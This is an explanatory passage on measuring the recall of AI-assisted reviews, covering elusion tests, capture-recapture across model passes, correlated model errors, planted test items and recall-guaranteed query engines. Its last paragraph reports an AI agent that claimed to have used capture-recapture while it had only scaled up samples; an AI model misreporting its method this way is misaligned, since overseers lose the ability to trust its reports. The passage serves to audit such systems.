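Lawyers who have to hand over relevant documents use the same method. They call the documents they don't plan to hand over the null set. In an elusion test, they read a random sample of the null set, and the share that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of legal discovery specialists, reports that this test is replacing direct estimates of recall, partly because relevant documents are often rare. If one document in 500 is relevant, a random sample of 2,400 documents from the whole collection would contain only about five relevant ones, too few to measure recall well.

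Samples of about 2,400 are customary. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces this to a formula for estimating a share to within two percentage points at 95% confidence,

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 2,400.

*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that quoting such a margin is just an obscure way of giving the sample size. The margin is also far too wide to be useful for rare items. Two percentage points of the 9,820 unflagged invoices is 196, more than the model found. The margin is this wide because the formula assumes the worst case, in which half the documents are relevant. If a sample of 2,400 documents contains no relevant ones, the rule of three gives a much tighter upper bound of 0.125% on the share that are relevant.

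Recall can be poor even when the elusion rate is low, as a 2023 patent case illustrates. Deal Genius, one of the parties, repeated its email searches and handed over 54 documents. It then read 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The null set later grew to 662,502 documents. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, Favro estimated that about 530 of them were relevant. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the 95% interval for that estimate runs from about 70 to 2,000. Even 70 is more than the 54 documents handed over, so the searches probably found less than half of the relevant documents.

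A further keyword search then found 28 relevant documents, none of them in the sample. Favro, whom the court had appointed to oversee such disputes, took this as a reason to doubt the test. But a sample of that size had only about an 11% chance of including any of the 28, so their absence doesn't show that the test went wrong. Random sampling works well for estimating how many documents are missing, but poorly for finding them. Favro ordered the company to review 50 more documents from another targeted search.

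Favro gives 2% as an example of an elusion rate that the two sides might agree to accept. If only 1% of a collection is relevant, a search that found nothing would have an elusion rate of 1% and pass. The rate is of little use until someone converts it into a number of missed documents and compares that with the number found.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents reviewers marked as relevant. If 30 of the model's 180 flags were wrong, the worst-case recall would be 150/(150 + 98), or 60%.

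### Comparing two passes

Running the check twice gives a different kind of estimate. Suppose one pass finds 90 breaches, another finds 80, and 72 are in both lists. The second pass found 72 of the first pass's 90, or 80%. If it finds the same share of all breaches, its 80 must be 80% of the total, so the total is 100. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found in each pass and n₁₂ is the number found in both. The two lists together contain 90 + 80 − 72 = 98 breaches, so about two are missing from both.

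Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and count how many animals in a second catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions the method's use for software faults and for articles in literature searches, and *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies a more elaborate version to deaths in the Gaza conflict.

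The standard error of the estimate is approximately

√(n₁ × n₂ × (n₁ − n₁₂) × (n₂ − n₁₂) / n₁₂³),

which is 1.7 here, so the total is probably between 98 and 103. Small lists give much vaguer results. If two reviewers of a code change find nine and eight defects with four in common, the estimated total is 18, with a standard error of nearly five.

The formula assumes that the entries are correct. If ten of the 90 items from the first pass were false alarms that the second pass did not share, the estimate should be 80 × 80 / 72, or about 89. The program that compares the lists also has to recognise the same item under different names, because each failed match lowers the overlap and raises the estimate. The second pass must be run without the first list, because a model asked to find what is missing from a list will avoid repeating its entries, which makes the overlap meaningless.

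The most important assumption is that finding an item in one pass doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. Suppose another 20 breaches depend on a spending limit in an annex that neither pass received. The counts would still be 90, 80 and 72, and the estimate would still be 100. But the true total would be 120, so the combined lists would have a recall of 82% rather than 98%.

This happened when Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice on the same records. Each list had about 261 eligible studies, and about 247 of them were on both lists. The formula therefore gives a total of 277, but at least 316 studies were eligible.

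### How strongly models' errors agree

Using a different model for the second pass should help, but less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. In *FinGREAT* (2026), 44 models classified 483 passages from financial documents. The two most accurate commercial models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each misclassified 35 passages, and 27 of these were the same. Independent errors would have overlapped on only two or three passages. Some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous passages rather than similarities between the models.

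Other studies measure agreement with a correlation, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. The average was 0.39 between the nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product labels, found 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models had an average correlation of 0.21, and neither the model family nor the style of prompt explained the shared errors. *Nine Judges* converts a correlation φ among k models into an equivalent number of independent ones,

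k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which is about 2.2 for its nine models and 3.5 for the ten in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

Even a moderate correlation ruins the two-pass estimate. The next table assumes 1,000 breaches and two passes that each find 90% of them.

| Correlation between misses | Found by at least one pass | Estimated missing | Actually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.21 | 971 | 6 | 29 |
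| 0.34 | 959 | 4 | 41 |
| 0.53 | 942 | 2 | 58 |

As the correlation between errors rises, more breaches are missed, but the estimate of how many were missed falls. The measured correlations come from judging tasks and include false alarms as well as misses, so the table is only a rough guide to an invoice check. False alarms may behave differently from misses. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), most false alarms came from only one or two of the five models, but misses were hard to study because a model that misses an attack often names nothing to compare. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

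*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested pairs of reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 64 of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. The mixed pair clearly did better than two Opus reviews, but not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Song reports a 41.2% overlap between Opus and GPT-5.4, or 35 of the 85 errors. From that overlap, the two-pass formula would estimate a total of at most 103 errors, far below the true 150. Song's scoring program matched findings to errors partly by keywords, so it may have counted some correct findings as misses.

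More passes allow better estimates. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that let some bugs be harder to find than others and some testers be better than others. One of the simplest, Chao's estimator, adds

f₁² / (2f₂)

to the number of different items found, where f₁ is the number found in exactly one pass and f₂ the number found in exactly two. If several passes find 98 breaches, 12 of them once and 18 of them twice, about four more are missing. When items differ in difficulty, this is a lower limit. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses such estimates to decide when people can stop reading documents, and its more cautious version relies on the 95% interval instead of the estimate itself. For software inspections, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness*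 (2014) puts the minimum for suitable results at four inspectors.

No version of the estimate can count items that every pass is certain to miss, but a person can sometimes find them. In Figalová and colleagues' study, seven eligible studies each appeared in only one of nine screening results, and that result always came from human screeners. If two passes are possible, it is therefore better to have a person do one of them, at least on part of the material.

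### Planting known items

An auditor can also add breaches to the input and see how many the model finds. If it finds 45 of 50 planted breaches, its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of 78% to 97%. If it also flags 180 real breaches, the estimated number of real breaches is 180/0.9 = 200, so it missed about 20. Even finding 10 out of 10 planted breaches shows with 95% confidence only that recall is above 74%. Showing that recall is above 95% takes 59 out of 59.

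The estimate applies to the real breaches only if they are as easy to find as the planted ones. Suppose 80% of real breaches are missing receipts and 20% are purchases split to stay under a limit. If the model finds 98% of the missing receipts and half of the split purchases, its true recall is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 88%, but an auditor who plants only missing receipts will measure 98%.

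In Mahmud's tests on circuit designs, easy planted bugs also made most of the reviewers look better than they were, because ten of the 12 models missed real bugs more often than artificial ones. Mahmud suggests that an artificial bug, such as a swapped operator, stands out as a single wrong symbol, while a real bug in AI-written code is surrounded by code that looks right.

*SWE-Hub* (2026) describes two ways to make subtler bugs. In the first, a model gets a program with the body of one function removed and rewrites it. This tends to produce the oversights of a hurried programmer, such as failing to handle empty lists. In the second, a model gets working code and has to add a logical error that makes an existing test fail, without leaving a comment that reveals the error.

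For invoices, breaches that earlier audits confirmed are a good source of test cases, once the names, dates and amounts are changed. The auditor should match the mix of rules and include borderline amounts and breaches that depend on a second document. Past breaches are still somewhat too easy to find, because somebody already found them. Those discovered by accident, such as through a supplier's complaint, are especially valuable because the usual check had missed them.

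Planted invoices should have the same format as real ones, be spread through the whole input, and be few in number. Adding 1,000 planted breaches to a pile with 200 real ones would raise the share of breaches from 2% to 11%, and when a model judges invoices in batches, its verdicts can depend on what else is in the batch. Planting five in every monthly check gives 60 results a year without this distortion. The auditor keeps a hidden list of the planted invoices, and a program removes them from the answer before anyone acts on it.

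### Query engines that promise a recall target

Some database systems let users filter records by a condition in ordinary language and set a target for recall. One is LOTUS, which *Semantic Operators* (2024) introduced. Its reference procedure has a strong model judge every record separately. To save money, LOTUS approximates this result in four steps:

1. A small model judges every record, and its probability of answering "true" becomes the record's score.
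2. The strong model labels a sample of the records.
3. LOTUS uses these labels to choose an upper and a lower threshold for the score.
4. It accepts records above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the strong model.

The lower threshold determines recall, because relevant records below it are missed. Suppose the target is 90% and the strong model finds 50 relevant records in a random sample. If the threshold is set so that 45 of the 50 exceed it, true recall will fall short of the target about half the time because of sampling error. To be 95% sure of meeting the target, at least 49 of the 50 must exceed the threshold. Lowering the threshold this far also gives the strong model more irrelevant records to judge.

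If 1% of records are relevant, finding 50 in a random sample takes about 5,000 labels. LOTUS therefore samples high-scoring records more often and corrects for this by giving each of them less weight. The technique comes from *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (2020), which found that sampling in proportion to the square root of the score worked better than uniform sampling. The correction is essential because, according to *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025), setting a threshold from an ordinary validation set gives no guarantee on recall.

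The LOTUS guarantee has a stated chance of failure, which was 20% in the LOTUS tests. It covers finding most of the records that the strong model would accept, whether or not that model is right. If the strong model recognises 85% of real breaches and the engine returns 90% of those, recall is about 77%. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states the same limit for accuracy, and notes that a guarantee about the truth requires a bound on the strong model's errors. The *CascadeFilter* guarantee also covers only the collection from which the sample came, so next month's invoices need a new sample.

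The statistics can also fail, because LOTUS relies on a normal approximation that can be inaccurate for small samples. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) tested the older method that LOTUS is based on and found cases where it missed its target more than 75% of the time, although the permitted failure rate was 10%. The paper's system, BARGAIN, uses a test that is valid for small samples.

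But Zeighami and colleagues also prove that when relevant records are very rare, no method can guarantee the recall target and still return a precise answer. Suppose ten of 10,000 records are relevant. A random sample of 100 contains none of them 90% of the time, which leaves no evidence for where to set the threshold, so the only way to be sure of meeting the target is to return everything. For such cases, BARGAIN offers a weaker guarantee, which assumes that relevant records are concentrated among those with high scores. An auditor looking for rare breaches needs to know which guarantee applies.

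*Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared four such systems on ten collections, with a target of 95% agreement with the strong model. The paper's adapted version of LOTUS met the target in 98.2% of runs, but its failures were concentrated in one collection, of legal contracts averaging about 8,200 words. BARGAIN was more reliable but sent more records to the strong model. ScaleDoc met the target in at least 95% of runs on only four of the ten collections.

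These results concern accuracy, which is as poor a guide to recall here as it is for monitors of rare events. One of the strong models judged only 6.5% of a collection of Enron emails relevant, so a system that returned no emails would meet a 90% accuracy target.

### What a report of the check should state

A report of a finished check should give its coverage, its estimated recall with an interval, and the method behind the estimate. For the invoices, it could read:

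| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The model returned a verdict for each of the 10,000 invoices, according to a comparison of invoice numbers. |
| Result | It flagged 180 invoices, and an accountant confirmed all of them as breaches. |
| Method | The accountant read a random 300 of the 9,820 unflagged invoices and found no breach. |
| Recall | At least 65%, with 95% confidence. The model may have missed up to 98 breaches. |
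| Not checked | Spending limits in the annex, which neither the model nor the accountant had. |

"No breaches found in the sample" would be true but much less useful, since many readers would take it to mean that recall was close to 100%. If the auditor also planted breaches, the report should give the recall estimate from those separately and describe how the auditor chose them. The two estimates depend on different assumptions, so a large difference between them is a reason to look for a kind of breach that the planted ones did not represent.

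The report should include the raw counts so that a reader can repeat the calculation, especially if an AI agent wrote it. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that had to estimate how many valuable documents several overlapping sources contained. The agent reported using capture-recapture, but it had only scaled up small samples and had never compared the sources for duplicates. If it had been required to report the size of each list and the overlap between them, the missing calculation would have been obvious.
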